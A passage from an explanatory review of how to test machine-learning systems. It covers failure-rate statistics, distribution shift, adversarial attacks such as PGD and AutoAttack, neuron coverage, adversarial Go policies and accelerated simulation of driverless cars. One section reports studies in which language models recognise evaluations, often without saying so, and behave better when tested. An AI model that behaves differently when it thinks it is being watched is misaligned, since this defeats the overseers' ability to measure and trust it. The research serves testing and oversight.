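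The result depends on the source of the 90% prior confidence, which could be the record of earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for an assessor who begins with no opinion of a development method. After n successes in n projects, the chance that the next succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so nine successes give 91%. But the projects must be similar, and the assessor must know that all nine products met a goal of this kind. Few developers of learned systems have such a record. The saving is also limited. For a requirement of one failure in a million trials and a goal ten times stricter, 90% prior confidence reduces the number of failure-free trials needed from about 3 million to 830,000. An earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), acknowledges that the approach doesn't solve all the problems of extreme requirements, though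 it can give enough confidence for less demanding ones.

All of these calculations also assume that the trials resemble use, that they are independent or the assessor has allowed for their dependence, that the oracle detects failures, and that the system does not change and behaves the same in tests as in use. If any of these assumptions is false, running more trials will not correct the resulting error.

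### When use differs from the test

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability can be stated only for a particular environment. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force gave an example in December 2021, reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. According to Simpson, it was then right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence in its answers was 90%.

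The 90% was therefore not a measured success rate, although the headline can give that impression. The account rests on one official's remarks and gives neither the number of images nor the accuracy under the original conditions. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, the account doesn't show which change caused the failure. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% in "real conditions", but Simpson described only a test. Even so, the case shows that a model's confidence cannot replace an oracle, since it stayed high when the answers were wrong.

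A test can greatly underestimate a system's failure rate if it leaves out even a small share of the conditions the system meets in use. Suppose a detector passes all 2,995 trials on images taken at an oblique angle, but 5% of its images in use are taken from overhead, and it fails on 75% of those. Its failure rate in use is then at least 3.75%, more than 37 times the 0.1% limit that the test appeared to establish.

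Military data are scarce, which makes it hard to collect the sample from the conditions of use. Defense One notes that there may be plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles. Where the data exist, a tester can guard against changes in how often each condition occurs by testing each one separately. If a detector passes 2,995 trials in each of ten conditions, the limit of 1 in 1,000 holds for any mixture of them, including one that an opponent chooses. This takes 29,950 trials, and the limit does not apply to conditions that were not tested.

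### Independent trials, reliable oracles and a fixed system

Failures often come in runs. A detector that misses a vehicle in one video frame will probably miss it in the next, so a thousand frames of one vehicle are far from a thousand independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes such runs with a second probability, the chance that a trial fails if the previous one failed. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and a failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, failures come in runs of ten on average, with long clean stretches between them. Ruling out that overall rate then takes about 29,900 clean trials, ten times as many as if the trials were independent.

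Testers can reduce the problem by counting each encounter with a vehicle as one trial, however many frames it spans. They can also vary the place, weather and crew between encounters. A day of video may then yield only a few dozen trials, but that number more accurately reflects how much evidence the video contains.

An imperfect oracle also raises the number of trials needed. If it overlooks half of all failures at random, the tester needs about 5,990 clean trials instead of 2,995. She can correct for this if she knows the share of failures the oracle misses, for example from a second team that checks part of the sample. But when the inspectors and the detector overlook the same camouflaged vehicles, the second team may overlook them too. Labour also limits testing, since judging 3 million trials at ten seconds an image takes more than 8,000 hours. Butler and Finelli make the same point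 about conventional software, where judging an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

If engineers repair the system after a failure, the earlier clean trials were of a different system. Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the system for a long time without the repair causing a failure. If engineers retrain a neural network every month, the count of clean trials since the last retraining might never reach 2,995.

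Recent research on driverless cars has sought ways to reuse some of the evidence from earlier software versions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that count the old version's safe operation as evidence for the new one, assuming the change was an improvement. Another extension, "confidence bootstrapping", links each stage of a gradual deployment to the confidence gained so far, so that few cars are exposed to risk early on. These methods help when engineers can defend the assumption of improvement, but after retraining that assumption itself needs testing. Developers also cannot rely on a falling number of interventions by safety drivers, since the 2020 reply to Kalra and Paddock rejects extrapolating that trend as a basis for safety claims.

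### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike a missile detector, a large language model (a system that generates text and increasingly carries out tasks on computers) can behave differently when it detects a test. Test conversations that look realistic to their designers may still differ from real ones in ways the model can detect. If the model behaves better during tests, a sample with no failures will make it seem more reliable than it is.

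In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, measured how often models mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be under test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, in which training rewards successful outputs. The rate depends heavily on the test, since Apollo had also found such reasoning in up to a third of some runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When researchers from Apollo and OpenAI removed remarks about a test from the reasoning, covert harmful behaviour increased, and when they inserted such remarks, it decreased. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of those models' good results.

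*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by Apollo and OpenAI, found that models reasoned more about grading and oversight as they underwent training aimed at capabilities. Developers may therefore make their models harder to test without intending to.

Newer models are also better at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked where each came from. The score was the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best in its family. In an earlier study of nine models (Needham and colleagues, 2025), the best score was 0.83,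 but on different transcripts. Both studies measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

Counting how often models mention being tested is no longer a reliable way to check whether they recognize tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Recognition of tests, measured by asking the model after the interaction, rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who counted only the mentions would have concluded that recognition had fallen.

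Donnelly and colleagues then tried to detect silent recognition from a model's internal activity. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning it in its reasoning. The symbol served as a label for each conversation, but none of the detection methods they tried, which did not have access to the symbol's meaning, predicted it reliably. The experiment covers some kinds of test better than others. When told only that it belonged to the family of models with this habit, the model used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on 2.6% of harmful requests from the safety test StrongREJECT.

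How much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test is still uncertain. Knecht and colleagues (2026, as summarised by Donnelly and colleagues) inserted and removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the answers. That conflicts with the Apollo and OpenAI result, although the two studies used different models and tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

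The number of clean trials needed depends on how often a model recognises that it is being tested and how it then behaves. Suppose it recognises a random 45.5% of trials and never fails in those. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes about 5,500 clean trials instead of 2,995, which is a manageable increase. If it recognises every trial, no number of trials is enough. Recognition is also a bigger problem when it occurs mainly in trials with a strong incentive to misbehave, because the model could then pass a very long test without revealing its worst failures.

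Developers can respond by building tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes simulated deployment as a better way than traditional evaluations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in use. In one technique, testers take a real conversation, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. The sample then contains real users' messages in roughly the proportions found in use. However, it also contains the old model's earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that produced a conversation still influenced judgements of whether the conversation was a test, even after they had regenerated the last nine messages. For models that work alone for long periods, a test must also last as long as the real task, because a test built from short conversations would miss any failure that takes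 hours of work to develop. After incidents with a long-running model led it to pause internal deployment, OpenAI concluded that evaluations should match the length of real runs as well as their distribution.

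## Searching on purpose for failing inputs

Running 2,995 random trials can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but the trials have only a 0.3% chance of including a failure that occurs once in a million uses. A search program can find such a failure much sooner because it uses each test result to choose the next input.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compares two rare failures. In the first, an ordinary program fails only when its input is one particular 32-bit number, so a random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of exposing the failure. In the second, an image classifier mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, which random photographs would rarely expose because few show clowns. The ordinary program's output gives no sign that an input is close to the failing one. But a network's confidence changes gradually with the image, so a search program can measure whether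 a small change has brought the image closer to a wrong answer.

### Why search finds what sampling misses

A simplified classifier shows how much more effective a deliberate search can be than random changes. Its input is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies each number by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and labels the photograph "truck" if the total is positive. For one photograph of a truck, the total is 0.5. A tester may change each number by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. If she changes every number by that amount in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.017. If she instead chooses each direction to lower the total, it falls by 0.96 and the classifier gives the wrong label. For random changes to lower the total by the 0.5 needed, they would have to fall almost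 29 standard deviations below their average effect of zero.

The number of failures a search finds does not measure how often a system fails in use. The program that Pei and colleagues wrote took less than a second on average to produce a failing input on a laptop, yet some of the networks it tested classify 98% to 99% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly. A faster laptop would have found more failures in the same networks without changing their reliability in use. If an opponent is searching for failing inputs, how often the system fails in use depends on the opponent's skill and access to the system.

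### A gradient attack step by step

The standard search method for image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes it as maximising a loss, a number that rises as the network becomes less confident in the correct class. PGD has six steps.

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, and fix the allowed set. This usually contains every image in which no number differs from the original by more than a limit ε. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a common limit is 8/255.
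2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This shows, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every number a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. On a scale of 0 to 255, if a pixel value started at 100 and the step takes it to 111, the projection returns it to 108.
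5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps 100 times. The gradient of a real network changes as the image changes, so one large step would often go astray. If the network's answer becomes wrong, the image is a counterexample.
6. If the answer stays correct, restart from a random point in the allowed set, because the search may have stopped where no small step increases the loss.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign ∇L(xₖ)), where L is the loss, η the step size and P the projection.

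### Weak attacks and false assurance

Researchers summarise an attack's results as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. A stronger attack can only lower this figure, so a published robust accuracy is at best an upper limit on the true value. If an attack finds no failing inputs, the network may be robust, or the attack may be too weak to find them.

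A common weakness of PGD comes from rounding in computer arithmetic. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes and scores of 5 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 99.3%. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves every decision unchanged, but makes the second class's probability so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, then becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made the attack far more effective.

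Their remedy was AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a new loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image, keeps those that help, and uses no gradients. The table gives the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, with changes limited to about 8/255. The networks are Atzmon's, one that Madry and colleagues (2018) trained on attacked images, and one by Xiao and colleagues (2020).

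| | Madry | Atzmon | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 87.1% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 44.8% | 79.7% | 40.0% |
| PGD, new loss | 44.3% | 41.2% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 40.7% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| All four together | 44.0% | 40.2% | 18.5% |
| Robust accuracy first published | 47.0% | 43.2% | 52.4% |

FAB found no counterexamples in Xiao's network, while Square Attack, which uses random search, found them for most images. A tester who used only FAB would have reported that the network resisted attack perfectly. On Madry's network, however, Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks, so no single attack is a safe choice.

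Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. One digit classifier had a reported robust accuracy of 64%, which fell to zero under AutoAttack. Most of the original teams had tested their own defences, and some had tried to follow published testing guidelines.

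These percentages come from networks built in 2020 or earlier and provide little evidence about the robustness of later ones. Robustness also remained hard to measure. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public ranking RobustBench listed more than 120 defences by 2022, giving each one's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known under any attack. The second figure is needed because other attacks sometimes do better than AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed only as a minimum test. A developer can also deliberately hide counterexamples from gradient attacks, which offers a way to score the attacks.

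### Neuron coverage

PGD looks for any failure near a given image, and a thousand runs may all find the same weakness. Pei and colleagues wanted a search that would explore more of the network, so they borrowed the idea of code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. Code coverage itself is useless here, because one random input typically ran all the code of the systems they tested while activating less than 10% of the neurons.

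A neuron is a small computing unit in a network that outputs a number for each input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* requires the output to exceed the threshold for every input, but the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear, and *RobOT* (2021) states the definition correctly.) If a picture of a red car puts five of a network's eight neurons above the threshold, that picture alone gives a coverage of 62.5%.

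DeepXplore needs several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an image that all of them put in the same class c, selects one network at random, and follows the gradient of

(the other networks' confidence in c) − λ₁ × (the selected network's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (the output of one inactive neuron).

The first two terms push the networks towards disagreement, which serves as the oracle. The third raises coverage, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three. Users can limit the changes to plausible ones, such as darkening the picture or adding specks of dirt to the lens. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a bend, but when the picture was slightly darker, it turned right, towards the guardrail. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on five data sets and found thousands of failures. The generated inputs reached 34.4% higher coverage on average than the same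 number of random inputs.

### Whether coverage predicts fault finding

DeepXplore's results do not show which part of the formula led to the failures it found. The first two terms direct the search toward failures, and the search might have found just as many without the third. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued that searching directly for failures probably explains why earlier methods found the faults that had been attributed to high coverage. Their preliminary exploration indicated that adversarial examples occur almost everywhere in the space that the coverage criteria divide up. If so, a search aimed at failures would find them whether or not it also raised coverage.

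Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the link on a larger scale. To raise coverage, they modified two gradient attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, by adding a term that rewards more even activity across neurons. By varying the term's weight, they generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They then correlated coverage with the attack's success rate for each of the 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four activation thresholds. Of these correlations, 33 were negative and only two were strongly positive. Both came from one network of 3,206 neurons under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Even there, the sign of the correlation depended on the threshold, with +0.76 at a threshold of 0.2 and −0.67 at zero.

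The average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% at its highest weight. Part of this fall is built into the experiment, because an attack with two aims usually has to trade one against the other. The result shows that pursuing coverage makes a search less productive, but it is weaker evidence about test sets collected in other ways, where high coverage doesn't reduce the number of failures found. Harel-Canada and colleagues did not call neuron coverage useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a separate comparison by Yan and colleagues, which found a coverage-driven search program less effective than plain PGD. Retraining networks on the program's output also did not improve their quality in step with coverage.

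Other researchers found the original measure too crude and proposed better ones. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) adapts a criterion from safety-critical software that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome by itself. According to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), one version checks whether a change of sign in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on the parts of a network that matter most to its decisions. TensorFuzz, one of many tools in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), groups similar patterns of neuron output and counts the groups.

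Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, abandons thresholds and measures how widely the outputs of the neurons in each layer vary, separately and together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a poor measure of coverage because adding tests can lower it. For a single neuron, two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two more with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed updating the value only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the final value is 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and 100 if the larger ones do. In experiments on real networks, reordering the tests lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.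 Kim and colleagues accept that it may still help to guide a search program.

In the newest study, *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied several types of coverage criteria, including NLC, to language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMa. Failing inputs raise coverage, but so does any unfamiliar input, so as a control they compared inputs that caused errors with inputs that merely contained noise. The inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. Coverage rose with the variety of the test set in 26 of 33 cases by one measure of variety and 30 of 33 by another. Using coverage to guide a search increased the output of adversarial examples by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction. Either gain is small given how much computation coverage requires on large models.

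Even a better measure of neuron activity would lack what makes coverage useful in ordinary software. Ashmore and Banks explain why in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (2021), a set of slides from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In ordinary safety-related software, engineers derive tests from the requirements and then check which code the tests have run. If every test passes but some code has not run, a requirement is missing, the code is unnecessary, or the tests are incomplete. An inactive neuron supports no such conclusion, because there is no complete set of requirements and the relationship between a neuron's activity and the network's behaviour is poorly understood. Ashmore and Banks conclude that neuron coverage cannot give the same confidence. They see other uses for it, such as comparing how the network responds to the test set and to the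 training data, or detecting unusual activity in operation.

### Choosing which inputs to label first

Search can also select from existing data. A team may have a million unlabelled images from the field and enough money to label a thousand, so it wants to label those on which the network is most likely to be wrong. DeepGini, a method by Feng and colleagues, scores each image using only the probabilities the network gives to the classes. The score is 1 − Σpᵢ², the chance that two classes drawn independently with those probabilities would differ. An image with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% scores 0.04, while one with 40%, 35% and 25% scores 0.66, so the team labels the second image first.

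Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison with 32,200 trained models, because chance variation in training can affect how well some of these methods perform. They confirmed that DeepGini beats neuron coverage and surprise coverage, which measures how far a network's internal activity differs from its activity on the training data. But simpler scores did equally well, including the probability of the most likely class. This is not very surprising, because with only two classes DeepGini, entropy and the top probability always put images in the same order, and with more classes they often agree.

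Simple scores should therefore be the baseline for any newer method. However, they all rank confident errors last, so they would have helped little with the experimental Air Force program, which stayed confident when it was wrong. Recent methods, such as the one by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, also try to avoid selecting many images that reveal the same problem.

Deliberately selected images cannot directly give a model's overall failure rate. Suppose a team labels the 500 images out of 10,000 that the model is least certain about and finds 200 errors. The error rate is 40% for those 500 images and at least 2% for all 10,000. Estimating the overall rate more closely requires a separate random sample.

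### Generated inputs that are not fair tests

Field images show something real, but a program that creates images can produce one that no longer belongs to the task. A wrong answer to such an image is a false alarm. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image can be unrealistic, since a dog in strange colours is still recognisable as a dog. Its original label may also no longer apply. If a generator turns a handwritten 5 into a clear 6 and the network answers "6", the generator records a failure even though the network is right.

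They compared five generators, including DeepXplore, on three classification tasks, using two automatic validators and 220 human assessors. DeepXplore changes pixels, so its images stay close to the originals and mostly resemble those used in a deliberate attack. Sinvad changes the compact description that another network uses to draw an image, and its images can differ more from the originals. DeepJanus represents a digit as a set of curves and bends them, which keeps the digits plausible but requires a good model of what digits look like.

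The automatic validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs and agreed with people 78% of the time. If that rate of agreement held for the same mix of inputs, people would have judged between 6% and 38% of them invalid. At the validators' own rejection rate of 16%, 160 of every 1,000 reported failures may be spurious, before anyone checks for changed labels.

Automatic validators can also discard real failures. Like SMIRK's screening component, they reject images that a second network reproduces badly. Riccio and Tonella found that the validators perform poorly on complex images, and on simple images that look unlike the original data but remain valid to people. These last images may be the ones a tester most needs. Aiming for higher coverage makes the problem worse, since Harel-Canada and colleagues found that higher coverage was associated with less natural images in 44 of 64 results.

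### Beating Go programs that beat every human

The rules of the board game Go determine which moves are legal and who has won, so validity is not in question. KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to defeat KataGo, and these won more than 97% of their games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings. The attacking programs do not play Go well, but they lead KataGo into positions where it makes serious blunders. This is a search over sequences of moves, similar to the searches that testers run over sequences of events in a simulator.

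Ordinary testing would have been unlikely to reveal the weakness. If KataGo had won 2,995 games in a row against strong human players, a tester could have correctly ruled out a losing rate of 1 in 1,000 against such players. But strong players try to play well, so they seldom reach the positions that the attack exploits. The attacker reaches them in nearly every game, and KataGo loses 97% of its games against the attacker.

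Two further results matter for any system with an adversary. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, so an opponent who cannot obtain a system may be able to use a similar one to develop an attack against it. Human experts could also learn the method and beat the programs consistently without a computer's help, so an attack that may take a great deal of computing to find may take none to use.

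Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had undergone adversarial training, which adds the attack to the program's training. Go should be an easy case for the defender, because a computer can play unlimited practice games and score each one exactly. Engineers who retrain a system after an attack therefore need to run a new search against the retrained version, since a clean result against the old attack may show only that the system has learned to resist that attack.

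## Simulation and the gap between simulator and world

The program that beat KataGo led it, move by move, into positions where it blundered. Testers of cars, drones and robots run similar searches in a simulator, where the moves are gusts of wind, sensor errors and the actions of other drivers. If testers also know how often each disturbance occurs in use, they can estimate how likely a failure is as well as check whether one exists.

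### Three uses of a simulator

Finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure are separate tasks. Suppose a drone flies along a corridor in ten steps. In each step, wind pushes it sideways by a random distance, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The pushes add up, and the drone hits the right-hand wall if they total 10 metres or more to the right.

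A search for any failure might return a run with one gust of 10 metres and nine calm steps. This is a valid counterexample, but a gust ten standard deviations from the mean practically never occurs. The most likely failure is a run of ten gusts of 1 metre each, all to the right, which has a probability density more than 10¹⁹ times higher. The total push has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16 metres, so the probability of failure is about 1 in 1,300. This figure can't be calculated from either run alone because it depends on every possible failing run.

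A search that accepts any failure may find one that occurs in extreme conditions. Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to generate failures of a simulated car. The program learned to create dense fog, which disabled the car's perception and stopped it mid-drive. This weakness matters more if the car will often drive in fog that thick.

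### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) applied it to driverless cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, after earlier work on aircraft collision avoidance. The method treats the search as a sequential decision problem, in which a program chooses one action after another to earn the highest total reward. Each action is the next disturbance, x, and earns log p(x), where p(x) is its probability density. Unlikely disturbances therefore cost the program more. If the run ends without a failure, the program also loses a fixed penalty A, plus an amount that grows with the distance by which the system avoided failing:

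total reward = Σ log p(xₜ) − (0 if the system fails, otherwise A + B × miss distance).

The total for a failing run is the logarithm of that run's probability density, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. If the penalty is large enough, the run with the highest reward is the most likely failure. In the drone example, the single large gust scores −50 and the ten small gusts score −5, ignoring a constant shared by all runs. A calm run scores 0 before the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 5. Otherwise, the program can get the highest reward by leaving the drone undisturbed. The distance term guides the search before it has found any failure, because runs that come closer to failure score higher.

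The program can use reinforcement learning or the kind of tree search found in Go programs. It requires a good model of the disturbances, but no access to the internals of the system under test. If real gusts last for several steps, a model that treats each step as independent will greatly underestimate how often ten pushes in the same direction occur. The search may also settle on one failure and miss a more likely one.

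### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Suppose a system fails when a standard normal disturbance exceeds 4, which happens in about 3.2 runs in 100,000. To estimate the failure probability with a relative error of 10%, a tester who draws disturbances at their natural frequency needs about 100 failures, which takes about 3.2 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by drawing from a different distribution and correcting for the change. The most likely failing value is 4, so the tester draws from a normal distribution centred on 4, and half of her runs fail. She weights each failure by the density of its disturbance under the natural distribution divided by its density under the new one. For a disturbance x, this weight is e^(8 − 4x), so a failure at x = 4 counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and one at x = 5 as 0.000006. Her estimate is the sum of these weights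 divided by the number of runs. She now needs about 450 runs for a relative error of 10%, roughly 1/7,000 of the number she needed before.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails when the disturbance falls below −3, which nobody suspected. The true probability of failure is then 0.00138, but the new distribution produces a value below −3 only about once in 800 billion runs. After 450 runs, the tester will almost certainly report a probability close to 3.2 in 100,000, which is 44 times too low. She will still calculate an error of about 10%, because she uses only the failures she has seen. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average over endless repetitions would be right, but that average depends on extremely rare runs with weights of hundreds of millions, which she is almost certain never to see.

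In this case, 3,000 ordinary runs would have had a 98% chance of exposing a failure. One safeguard is to draw half of the runs from the natural distribution and calculate the weights for the mixture. No weight can then exceed 2, and a common failure in an unexpected place will soon appear.

### Learning from weaker agents

In a complex system, nobody can guess where to centre the new distribution, so Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to predict where failures would occur. They tested agents, programs that learn to act by trial and error, in two simulated worlds. One drove a car along randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and failed if the body fell over.

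A typical fully trained humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 runs, too rarely for a predictor to learn a pattern. Earlier versions of the agent, partway through training, had failed much more often, so the team trained the predictor on their records. To search for a failure, a program draws many starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

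To estimate the failure probability, the program draws starting conditions at their natural frequency and keeps each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, f. It then counts each observed failure as 1/√f failures and corrects the total for the share of conditions it kept. If the predicted risk is 25%, for example, it keeps half the conditions and counts each failure as two; if the risk is 0.01%, it keeps one in a hundred and counts each failure as a hundred. The square root gives the most precise estimate when the predictions are correct.

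| Runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the probability, random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the probability, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give the median, across five agents, of the expected number of runs. The last two give the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of an estimate within a factor of three of the true failure probability. The predictor helped much less with estimation because finding one failure requires only one dangerous starting condition, while estimating the probability requires finding all the important ones. The figures exclude the time needed to train the predictor. With training time included, the search for a humanoid failure was 61 times faster than random testing, rather than several thousand times faster.

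Uesato and colleagues also ranked 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training. After 500,000 random runs, 36 had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. Selecting an agent using the predictor-based estimates yielded one over three times as reliable as the expected choice from random testing.

The approach assumes that weaker agents fail in the same kinds of situation as the finished one. This does not always hold. When a simpler search replayed the starting conditions of failures recorded during training, one humanoid agent handled all of them correctly but still failed on others. The predictor can generalise beyond the recorded cases, but Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if it underrates some dangerous conditions, a limited number of runs will often underestimate the failure rate. They suggest running ordinary random tests in parallel and using the random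 tests' estimate if those tests find at least several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Accelerated driving tests

Road traffic is harder to sample because other drivers make new decisions every moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) first searched for any failure by training simulated drivers simply to cause crashes. In one result, three cars surrounded the test car and trapped it. To estimate how often crashes would occur, the team used recorded traffic to give each manoeuvre a natural probability. The surrounding cars drove normally most of the time, but at selected moments a trained network made a dangerous manoeuvre more likely. The team then weighted each crash by the ratio of its natural probability to its probability in the test.

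Most moments of driving involve no danger and provide no useful information about crashes. The team therefore removed them from the training data and joined the rest. On a simulated two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps. Without this filtering, the network failed to learn even the simpler task of causing crashes.

On that highway, one 400-metre test in about 6 million ended in a crash under natural traffic. Estimating this rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary tests but only 91,000 accelerated ones. Multiplying the number of tests by each method's crash rate gives about 30 ordinary crashes and about 290 accelerated ones. The accelerated method needs more crashes because they have different weights in the estimate, but it produces them about 20,000 times as often per test.

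The team also tested a real car on two tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, where ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million runs on each. The car's movements were real, but the frequencies of other drivers' behaviour still came from the simulator. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the rate in the simulated natural traffic. They argue that this traffic can represent the real world because they built it entirely from recorded driving, but running more accelerated tests cannot check that argument.

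Even inside the simulator, one version of the training method underestimated the crash rate. The team could see the error because they had also run about 234 million ordinary tests for comparison. A tester who uses acceleration to avoid running those tests would not have had that comparison.

The successor to this work assesses a complete driving system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined accelerated traffic with a set of predefined scenarios, similar to a driving test. They included routine situations because, in a study they cite, over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. In *Part II* (2026), they applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, which passed 6 of 14 scenario types. When a pedestrian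 crossed away from a crosswalk, the system collided in 79% of cases.

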